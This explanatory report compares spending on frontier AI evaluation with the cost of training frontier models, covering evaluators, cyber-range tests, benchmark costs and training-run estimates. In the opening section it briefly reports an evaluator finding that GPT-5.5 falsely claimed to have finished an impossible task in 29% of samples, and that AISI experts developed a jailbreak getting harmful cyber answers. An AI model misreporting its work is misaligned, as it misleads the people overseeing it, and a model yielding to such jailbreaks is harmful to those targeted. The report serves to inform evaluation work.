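# Spending on AI evaluation compared with the cost of developing frontier AI

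## What is an AI evaluation, and who carries it out?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards resist attempts to bypass them. The companies that build AI models run these tests, as do a small number of outside organisations and government bodies. The dispute over money is mostly about tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This group changes quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 belonged to it in April 2026, and by October the newest members included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

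In this report, a developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training is a very large computation that adjusts the numerical settings inside a model until it predicts its training data well. In 2026, Anthropic described how it first trained its model Claude Mythos Preview on material from the public internet, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models, then turned the result into an assistant through further rounds of "post-training". During this process, engineers save snapshots of the model, called checkpoints, and keep some versions without safeguards. Testers want the versions without safeguards because when a model refuses a question about weapons, they can't tell whether it could have answered correctly.

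Developers report test results in a system card, which they publish when they release a model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 includes tests of capability, behaviour and safeguards. Several groups measured how well the model could attack computer networks. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception, gave the model an impossible programming task and found that it falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent six hours developing a "jailbreak", a way of prompting that got harmful answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied.

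Much of this is pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a model's public release, though the developer's staff may already be using the model. Anthropic's staff, for example, had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

### One test, from design to system card

An evaluation might test whether a model could break into a company's network with little human help. AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, already had "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. But each puzzle tests one skill, and a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI built a simulated corporate network, or cyber range, named The Last Ones. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. In *Our evaluation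 of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

Evaluators connect the model to software that lets it issue commands, give it standard hacking tools and initial access to the network, and leave it to work. The model's goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. Each complete attempt at the task, called a rollout, can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. AISI gave GPT-5.5 ten rollouts, so testing one model on this task could use up to a billion tokens.

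Grading is comparatively easy here, because the attack either reaches the database or it doesn't. Attempts that fall short earn partial credit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 32 steps form nine milestones, and that evaluators record how far along them the model got. Many other tests need human experts to grade the answers using a marking scheme, or a second AI model, whose reliability someone then has to check.

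OpenAI reported in a single line of the system card that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten tries on an AISI range, and added a few sentences of context.

Ten attempts is a small sample, so GPT-5.5's single success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45% (the exact 95% binomial interval). Mythos Preview's three successes in ten are compatible with about 7% to 65%, so the two scores alone cannot establish which model is the better attacker. More rollouts would narrow these intervals but cost more. The token ceiling also matters, because AISI saw performance still rising as attempts approached it. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI limited its conclusion about GPT-5.5 to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

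The result also depends on which checkpoint of the model is tested. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* (2026) reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which AISI received later, finished the range in six out of ten attempts. Scoring rules also differ. OpenAI uses a separate set of 15 cyber ranges and counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 under that rule.

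For reasons like these, some researchers want system cards to carry more detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has developers state how many items a test contained, who wrote the answer key, which version of the model they tested, how much scores varied over repeated runs, and what time and tools any human comparison group had. Someone has to do the work behind each of these details, such as writing the answer key or repeating the runs.

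### What counts as spending on evaluation

Building a test, running it and researching better methods are different jobs with different costs. Building the cyber range The Last Ones took specialist labour, some of it from outside the institute. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from the security firm SpecterOps, includes thanks from AISI for the firm's help in designing and building the institute's ranges. AISI could then run the finished range on one model after another, and the main costs of each new run were computation and staff time to supervise it and read the records.

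Tests also become too easy as models improve. When the best models regularly finish a range, it no longer separates strong models from stronger ones, and someone has to build a harder one. AISI wrote in its report on Mythos Preview that ranges without defences would soon reach that point, and that it was turning to simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time response. Building tests is therefore a recurring expense, and new ones are needed sooner when AI progresses faster.

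Research on methods aims to make the results of any test more trustworthy. For example, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reuses data from The Last Ones and other tests to study how the token allowance changes a model's score. Optstop, an open-source tool that AISI released in 2026, keeps running a test where the result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise enough. Such research can lower the cost of every later run.

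Budgets seldom separate the three, partly because the same people often do all of them. AISI publishes one annual funding figure that covers building tests, running them, studying methods, and researching what it calls solutions.

That last item is harder to classify, because evaluation is only one part of AI safety research, which also includes work on making models safer. AISI's ten rollouts on GPT-5.5 are clearly evaluation, but the Alignment Project, which AISI also leads, gives grants for research into making AI systems act as their designers intend. It had £27 million for about 60 projects by February 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Counting that money as testing would overstate what Britain spends on evaluation.

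A study that AISI published in October 2026 is harder to classify. Its researchers tested whether developers could make protein AI models with downloadable weights (the numerical settings that training produces) safer by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked and was selective, but its effect might not survive further training. The study is an evaluation by the definition above because it tested a safeguard. It also explored how to build safer models, so a finance officer could reasonably file it under research.

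A workable rule is to count work as evaluation if it produces a measurement of a model or a safeguard, or a better way of measuring one, but not if it produces a safer model or a new safeguard. By this rule, the filtering study narrowly counts as evaluation. Other people will define evaluation differently, and that alone can make two honest estimates of spending on it differ.

### Who does the testing

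Developers do most of the publicly reported testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study of 75 public system cards, traced 519 evaluations to the organisations behind them and found that 68% were internal. That percentage is a share of the number of tests, not of effort or money, and it covers only what developers chose to disclose.

A developer has more access to its own models and internal data than any outsider. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. To estimate how often GPT-5.5 would produce content that it forbids, OpenAI also took recent conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write new final replies. Outsiders don't have these bugs or conversations. Anthropic can compare snapshots of a model throughout training, and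 it held back an early version of Mythos Preview from wide internal use for a 24-hour review. However, developers have a conflict of interest because they want to sell the models they test.

Independent evaluators are separate from both developers and government. Some are non-profits, such as SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and others are commercial, such as the security company Irregular. They use tests that the developer did not write, and they can run the same tests on unreleased models from competing companies. A developer can usually examine a rival's model only after release.

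Outside evaluators have a narrow view of any one company. SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with filters on biological content switched off. The released model differed slightly from both, so SecureBio planned to repeat the work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard for them to judge whether a company's internal precautions are adequate. The developer often decides whether outside testing happens at all. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for independent evaluation of dangerous capabilities "when available and feasible" if OpenAI deems that a release warrants deeper testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that some evaluators also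 take money from the developers whose models they help to test.

Government institutes test frontier models. Britain's is AISI. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives its current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

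These institutes can use state secrets in their evaluations. Judging whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon may require information that no company or charity holds. In May 2026 CAISI announced that its agreements with developers supported testing in classified environments, that evaluators from across government could take part, and that developers frequently supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The two institutes also work together. They ran The Last Ones on Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (2026).

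The same closeness to the state can keep results from the public. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, though its internal testing continued, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. An independent evaluator isn't subject to such orders, but a developer's terms of access may restrict what it can publish.

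AISI's access to models is not secure either, because it depends on voluntary agreements. In September 2026 AISI acknowledged that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to any organisation outside the United States. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) cited a report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep further models from the British testers until American authorities had examined them. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the British AI minister said in October that AISI was now testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

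### The charge of underfunding

Critics say that the evaluation of frontier models has been short of money and staff for years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the American centre, CAISI, which it says "lacks money, authority and influence".

People who debate spending on evaluation usually compare it with the cost of training models, or compare the number of testers with the number of people developers employ. They also compare testers' resources with the work that governments and developers ask of them. New laws are adding to that work. Illinois's SB 315 (2026), for example, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with its safety rules.

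## What does it cost to develop a frontier model?

The final training run, the large computation that produces a released model, can cost less than a tenth of what a developer spends in a year on computing for research and training. OpenAI probably spent around $400 million on the final run for GPT-4.5, which it released in early 2025. It spent about $5 billion on all its computing for research and training in 2024, the year of that run. Both figures are outsiders' estimates based on data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, chips and companies.

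### The final training run

A developer that owns its chips doesn't receive a bill for a training run. It buys the hardware once and uses it for several models, so anyone estimating the cost of one run has to decide how much of the purchase to count. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, counted the value that the chips lose while the run lasts. Chips lose value because better ones keep arriving, at a rate that works out at about 28% a year in the paper. The formula is:

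> hardware cost of a run ≈ value of the chips when training starts × (hours each chip works ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the same yearly loss of value expressed as a continuous rate. The starting value is the purchase price of the chips, including their servers and networking equipment, minus the value lost since the chips came on the market.

Suppose a chip cost $10,000 by this count and is worth about $7,240 when training starts, a year after it came on the market. Over a run of 100 days, or 2,400 hours, it loses about $640 in value. That loss is the run's cost per chip, and the developer still owns a chip worth about $6,600. This is why two different figures for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, can both be right. The hardware cost about $800 million to buy, but the run used up only about $40 million in lost value and electricity.

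Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of electricity by multiplying the chips' working hours by their rated power, the average fraction of that power they draw, an allowance for cooling and other overheads, and the price per kilowatt-hour. Electricity averaged 9% of the cost of a run.

Staff costs are harder to estimate because outsiders seldom know who worked on a model or for how long. The researchers estimated them for only four models, by counting the people credited on each technical paper and multiplying by estimates of working time and pay. For three of the four, they assumed that a contributor spent between 5% and 80% of a full-time job on the model. Staff costs, including equity, made up between 29% and 49% of the cost of developing the four models. These percentages are only a rough guide because the assumptions behind them are so wide.

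If a developer rents its chips, as OpenAI did in 2024, a simpler method is to multiply the chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) by the rental price. Epoch AI did this for GPT-4.5. It estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and lasted 90 to 165 days, at a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so if the three errors are independent, the equivalent range for the cost is roughly $200 million to $750 million.

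Across the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, cost estimates based on rental prices were on average about twice as high as those from the write-off method, so GPT-4.5's $390 million isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's $40 million.

In 2024, the same researchers found that the cost of frontier training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If that continued, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. GPT-4.5's cost was close to the trend. Two years of growth from $40 million gives about $230 million, or $460 million after doubling to allow for rental prices.

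OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computation in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did, but Epoch AI thinks the total computation behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably larger. The cost of developing a model can therefore rise even when the final run is smaller.

Outsiders can't tell whether a billion-dollar training run has happened. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that developers would come close to that figure within the year, but he didn't publish accounts for any particular run. There appears to be no public estimate of the computation used to train any closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps to itself) released in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, an index of its work on costs with entries up to 24 November 2026, lists none.

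### Most research computing goes on other things

Before a final training run, developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. Epoch AI's estimate of what this cost OpenAI in 2024 starts from press reports on documents that the company gave to investors that September. According to the reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. The reports also listed $1 billion for research computing, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion and added the $3 billion for training, for a total of $5 billion.

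It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo. That period starts three months after the spending period does, to allow for the delay between training a model and releasing it. The estimate came to a little under $500 million, or 9.6% of the total spending.

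The doubling is a guess. Without it, the total would be $4 billion and the share about 12%. The investor documents also relied on projections for the last three months of 2024. But errors of this size wouldn't change the main conclusion. Even if GPT-4.5's training run cost $750 million, that would be only 15% of $5 billion.

One company's spending in one year could still be unusual. In January 2026, two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed their spending on computing for research and development. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Both publish most of their models, which makes the cost of their final training runs easier to estimate. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated this cost by converting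 the number of calculations behind each released model into chip-hours and multiplying by a rental price. By this estimate, final runs accounted for 22.6% of research and development computing spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because the research total still includes work on Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers only computing that it bought from other companies, so its true research spending may be higher and the share of final runs lower. The main text and appendix also differ on how fast chips run during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. The main text assumes 5% to 20% of top speed, while the appendix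 has 1% to 10%. Lower speeds would make the final runs more expensive.

The percentages are shares of spending, and the shares of computation would differ. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or after failed jobs. Final runs keep chips busier, so those runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

Neither Chinese company is at the frontier, and Denain and Wu suggest that followers might need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it's right.

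At the three companies, total spending on research computing was four to ten times the cost of the final runs. Cottier and colleagues had assumed a multiple of only 1.2 to 4, based mostly on older models. Part of the difference is that their multiple covers the work behind one model, including failed attempts and the developer's own evaluations, while the newer figures also include basic research and models that were never released. The company-wide total is a better measure of what a developer spends to stay at the frontier, but it is harder to obtain.

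### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend now

Anthropic's figures are more detailed because it has been preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later. US law makes companies liable for false statements in such filings, so these figures are more credible than figures leaked to the press. However, Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's accounts for 2026 are unaudited.

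Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. The company doesn't explain how it divides its computing between training, research and customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the filing that at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of the total, went to training, research and internal use. The estimate subtracts the spending on paying customers and up to $640 million for free users of Claude. Internal use includes employees running Claude for their own work, some of which has little to do with building the next model.

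Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending at nearly $10 billion, more than in the first two quarters combined. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the company's computing costs for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from a year earlier. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, which is consistent with You's figure.

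About $5 billion of the third-quarter bill was for computing that Anthropic rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. It rents this extra capacity when customers want more than it can supply, so the share left for research may have been smaller than in the first half. The two-thirds estimate may not hold for the whole year.

OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts. It has filed confidentially for a share sale, according to Tom's Hardware, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the sale won't happen in 2026. Epoch AI gives a projected figure of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2025. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That commitment covers all computing, including the cost of serving customers.

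These figures suggest that research and training made up a little over half of OpenAI's computing budget in 2025. The same share in 2026 would be about $27 billion. The actual figure could easily be lower, because the share was nearly three-quarters in 2024 and seems to be falling as the number of users grows. This estimate is rough and is much weaker evidence than Anthropic's accounts.

### Staff

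Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up about 170% in a year, according to Financial Express, so it must have had around 2,000 a year earlier. In the first nine months of 2026 it spent $4.8 billion on personnel, including pay in shares, as TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports. It spent almost four times as much on computing.

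Those totals cover the whole company, including people in sales and administration. The credits on technical papers are a better guide to how many people work on a model, although the examples are old. In their 2024 paper, Cottier and colleagues counted 25 contributors to GPT-3, 284 to GPT-4 and 941 to Google's Gemini Ultra. Many were involved only briefly. The researchers assumed that 428 of the people credited on Gemini Ultra typically spent about 1% of their working time on it.

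Headcount is also becoming a less reliable measure of how much work a developer does. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Some work that would once have required more engineers now appears in the accounts as spending on computing.

### Why data-centre spending is a poor guide

Published figures for technology companies' investment in AI are much larger, but they don't measure the cost of building frontier models. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected capital spending of the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for the year. In the third quarter, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*.

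Capital spending pays for buildings and equipment that companies will use for years. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Counting the whole $38 billion as a cost of the models trained there in the first year would overstate their cost, just as counting the full $800 million price of GPT-4's hardware would overstate the cost of GPT-4. Axios notes that some capital spending also goes on power contracts, leases for future data centres and the upkeep of existing systems.

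Frontier developers also use only part of the capacity. Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI computing probably goes to other purposes, although it has no firm estimate for each of the leading developers. The developers use a substantial part of their own computing to serve customers. Anthropic's annual rate of about $40 billion and OpenAI's planned $50 billion add up to roughly an eighth of the $700 billion, even including the cost of serving customers.

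Adding cloud companies' capital spending to AI developers' computing costs would count the same chips twice. When Google or Amazon buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, the cloud company records the purchase as capital spending and Anthropic records the rent as a computing cost.

Developers' long-term contracts cause similar confusion. According to Rijo, Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all of them for computing and infrastructure. That is more than 20 times what it now spends on computing in a year. Much of the money won't be due for years, and Anthropic's contract with Amazon runs until April 2036.

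## What does it cost to evaluate a frontier model?

In published accounts, running a model once through an agent test costs from under a dollar to about $10,000 in computing. An agent test gives the model tools and multi-step tasks, such as AISI's simulated network attack. Repeated runs multiply the cost, and writing the test or paying people to attempt it can cost more than the computing.

A rough formula for the bill is:

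> cost of an evaluation ≈ fixed costs + (tasks × repetitions × cost per rollout)

The fixed costs include writing the tasks and answer keys, building the software the model works in, and paying people to attempt the same tasks as a human baseline. Evaluators can spread these costs over many models, as AISI does with its cyber ranges. The cost per rollout covers tokens, any machines the model needs, and grading. It differs widely between models, so anyone comparing several has to calculate rollout costs separately for each one.

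### A worked example

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project based at Princeton University, has published unusually detailed costs. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They ran 21,730 rollouts, or attempts at a task, for about $40,000, an average of about $1.84 each.

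One pass through all nine benchmarks takes 1,117 tasks, according to the counts in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) by Hardy, Azam and colleagues. HAL's rollouts therefore equal about 19.5 passes, and the formula gives 1,117 × 19.5 × $1.84, or roughly $40,000 before fixed costs. The researchers made more than nine passes because they tried some models at two levels of reasoning effort and some benchmarks with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions).

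Costs varied widely around the average of $1.84. A run of the cheapest benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, cost $13 on average, or about 13 cents a task. Online Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, averaged more than $450 a run, or about $1.50 a task. Kapoor and colleagues didn't test Claude Opus 4.1 on it because they expected to pay about $20,000. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Opus 4.1, while Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

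The scaffold also affects the cost. On Online Mind2Web, running GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171, while running Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577 and scored two percentage points lower. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to the scaffold, but the models also differed, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

The $40,000 covers computing only. The paper has about 30 authors, and if each had spent just one week on the project at $2,500 a week, their time would have cost $75,000. Before HAL's shared software existed, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. The team spent $1,000 on runs of a customer-service benchmark, then had to discard the results after discovering that the official scaffold contained examples from the test. But OpenAI gave the project free credits for testing its models, so HAL probably paid less than $40,000 in cash.

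*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by the EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on evaluation methods, repeats HAL's total. Two details in the article don't match the underlying papers. It says the $40,000 covered 81 combinations of model and benchmark, each run once, but HAL's paper reports 186 runs and analyses 142 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The article also cites an "independent reproduction" that cost $46,000. That figure comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), but Ndzomga is one of HAL's co-authors and took the costs from HAL's own leaderboard after it had grown to 242 runs. The figure confirms HAL's arithmetic, but it doesn't come from a second run of the tests.

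HAL's tasks are also short compared with current safety tests. Its logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens, an average of 115,000 per rollout, at a cost of $16 per million tokens. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at The Last Ones. At HAL's average price, an attempt that used the full allowance would cost $1,600, and ten would cost $16,000. The true cost could be much lower, because providers give discounts when a model rereads text it has already processed, and HAL's cost figures leave out some of those discounts.

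### What repetition adds

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their evaluations only once because repeating them would have cost too much, so they couldn't say how much luck affected most of the scores.

Running everything eight times would raise HAL's computing bill from $40,000 to $320,000. If a benchmark has 50 tasks and an agent has an even chance of solving each, a single run gives a score with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Eight runs reduce the margin to about 5 points, so evaluators pay eight times as much for computing to make the result a little under three times as precise. The total bill rises by less than a factor of eight because the fixed costs stay the same.

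Repeated runs also let evaluators measure consistency. Hugging Face cites a result from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, in which an agent's score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. The lower figure is more informative for a company that wants to automate refunds, while a safety tester may be concerned by even one success in eight, because an attacker can keep trying. However, repeating the same 50 tasks can't show how the agent would do on different ones.

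### From questions to training runs

The cost per task depends mostly on what the model has to do. Answering a multiple-choice question may take a few hundred tokens, while an agent may work for hours and need its own computer. In some tests the agent trains a model itself, so the evaluator also has to pay for that training.

| Test | What one evaluation involves | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | Questions from 42 scenarios, for one language model | $85 to $10,926 for models reached through a paid service |
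| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600; median $163 |
| GAIA | 165 questions that need web research | $7.80 to $2,829; median $140 |
| RE-Bench | Seven research engineering tasks, up to eight hours each | $140 to $840, excluding the agent's tokens |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions, 24 hours each | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

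The ranges and single figures come from Hugging Face, and the medians from Ndzomga. All the figures describe models from 2022 to 2025, so they are more useful for comparing the costs of different tests than for estimating what it would cost to test a model released this autumn.

The $2,829 GAIA run is the most expensive on the leaderboard, at about 20 times the median. Hugging Face reports that a run at almost exactly that price, with OpenAI's o3, scored only 28.5%, while another agent scored 57.6% for $1,686.

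OpenAI's PaperBench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce recent machine-learning research from scratch. Evaluating an agent that runs on OpenAI's o1 model costs about $9,680 for 20 papers, slightly more than Hugging Face's rounded figure. The agent uses about $400 of tokens per paper, or $8,000 in all, and renting a graphics chip for 12 hours per paper adds about $360 in total. A second AI model then grades the work against 8,316 criteria, at $66 a paper, or $1,320 in all. Grading with o1, a stronger model, instead would cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 in all, nearly twice as much as running the agent.

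OpenAI also made a cheaper version that grades the agent's code without running it. This version costs about $4,200, but it can't show whether the code reproduces the paper's results. Eight runs of the full version would cost more than $75,000 for one agent.

### People and test material

Collecting a human baseline can cost much more than testing the model. The evaluator METR collected 71 attempts by human experts for RE-Bench, which measures how well agents do AI research engineering. If each attempt took the full eight hours, the baseline required 568 hours of work, or about $57,000 in pay at an assumed $100 an hour. The experts also had the same computing as the agents, which would add roughly $1,400 to $8,500 at the chip price Hugging Face uses. One pass by an agent needs at most $840 of chip time. METR can compare later models with the same 71 attempts, so the baseline's cost per model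 falls with each reuse.

Trials with human participants don't offer that saving to the same extent, because each new model requires a new group of people to use it. In these trials, some people attempt a task with a model's help and others without, which tests whether the model makes people more capable. The cost depends much more on wages than on the price of computing. A hypothetical trial with 100 participants who each work for 20 hours would need 2,000 hours of paid time, or $100,000 at $50 an hour, before the cost of supervisors, premises or equipment. Hugging Face's list of prices doesn't include any human trials.

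Some tests need material that evaluators have to buy. Chris Canal, chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that his company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

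At those prices, a test with only ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran a model. The flaws may not stay useful, because later models can learn about them once their details become public. Canal's figures are one executive's account of the market. Evaluators can also write artificial flaws more cheaply. One developer told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead, which would save money but let the model look for weaknesses in systems that other people use.

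### Why some tests are easier to shorten

Question-and-answer tests often contain far more questions than evaluators need to rank models. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) studied the results of 37 models on HELM, a collection of question sets from Stanford University. A tenth of the questions gave nearly the same ranking as the full set, and one in 400 was still enough to sort the models into the right small groups.

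Perlitz and colleagues turned this into a procedure that first tests each model on a small sample of questions. If the model is clearly far from the top, testing stops. Otherwise the model moves on to larger samples, and only models that might come first are tested on the full set. On seven new models, the procedure cut computation by a factor of up to 200 and changed the rankings only slightly.

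For frontier models, the saving would often be much smaller, because they are the ones likely to need the full set. Even the full version of HELM couldn't reliably identify the best model, because the top two would have changed places about 22% of the time with a different but equally reasonable choice of question sets. Perlitz and colleagues also warn against saving money by dropping whole subjects, because doing so made the rankings much less reliable than dropping individual questions did.

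Agent tests are harder to shorten because they have fewer tasks. A random sample of 650 of HELM's 65,000 questions gives a score to within about four percentage points, which is enough to separate many models, but the same hundredfold cut would leave less than one task in a 50-task agent test. Each agent task also produces a noisier result, because one early mistake can ruin a long attempt and the outcome depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

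Ndzomga cut 44% to 70% of the tasks from seven agent benchmarks by keeping only those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. The information a task gives about agents' relative ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of agents that solve it. This value is 0.25 for a task that half of them solve, but 0.01 for one that almost none solve. The reduced benchmarks preserved most of the ranking and were about 1.8 to 3.3 times shorter, slightly less than the 2 to 3.5 times that Hugging Face reports.

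This method suits leaderboards better than safety tests. Safety testers often want to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all, but the filter discards the hardest tasks, where a new ability would first appear. Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute capability. The method also requires full results from at least five to ten earlier agents, and the chosen tasks can become outdated after a large jump in capability, which a new frontier model may bring.

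Evaluators might save more by spreading their tasks over different benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 agent rollouts to find out what makes a ranking of models trustworthy. For a single benchmark, they define reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, as:

> reliability = *M* ÷ (*M* + *T*/tasks + *S*/scaffolds + *R*/(tasks × scaffolds))

*M* measures the real differences between models. *T* measures how much the models' relative performance changes from task to task, *S* measures how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and *R* measures the remaining noise. Adding tasks shrinks the *T* and *R* terms but does not change *S*/scaffolds. For the benchmarks in the study, even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by no more than about 0.1.

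When the aim is to rank models across many kinds of agent work, drawing the same number of tasks from nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues estimate that this approach could cut costs by up to 83%, or a factor of about six. Savings could therefore exceed a factor of 3.5, but the larger figure is a projection for one particular use and excludes the cost of setting up additional benchmarks.

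According to Hugging Face, there is no general way to shorten tests that involve training. Evaluators can set shorter time limits or use fewer datasets, but then they measure less. Hugging Face recommends publishing complete results so that other teams don't have to pay for the same run. It claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the shortening methods combined, but gives no calculation. A team that wants to check someone else's result still has to pay for its own run.

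### When testing costs more than training

Evaluation can cost more than training for some small models, but the evidence for this is often weaker than it looks. Hugging Face attributes the claim to an analysis by Perlitz and colleagues of Pythia, a family of 16 small language models released with 154 checkpoints each. Perlitz and colleagues wrote in passing that evaluation costs "may even surpass those of pretraining" when researchers test checkpoints, but they cited another paper for this and didn't analyse Pythia's costs themselves.

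A simple calculation shows what would have to happen. Training a standard language model on one token takes about three times as much computation as having the model process that token in a test. Testing every checkpoint therefore takes more computation than training when:

> checkpoints × tokens per test > 3 × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model on 300 billion tokens and tests 154 checkpoints. For testing to cost more than training, each test would have to use more than 5.8 billion tokens, over twice the number in HAL's entire set of logs. The model's size doesn't change this threshold, because it affects the costs of training and testing in the same proportion. Testing may use chips less efficiently than training does, which would lower the threshold. But with ordinary question sets, testing even this many checkpoints would probably cost less than training the model.

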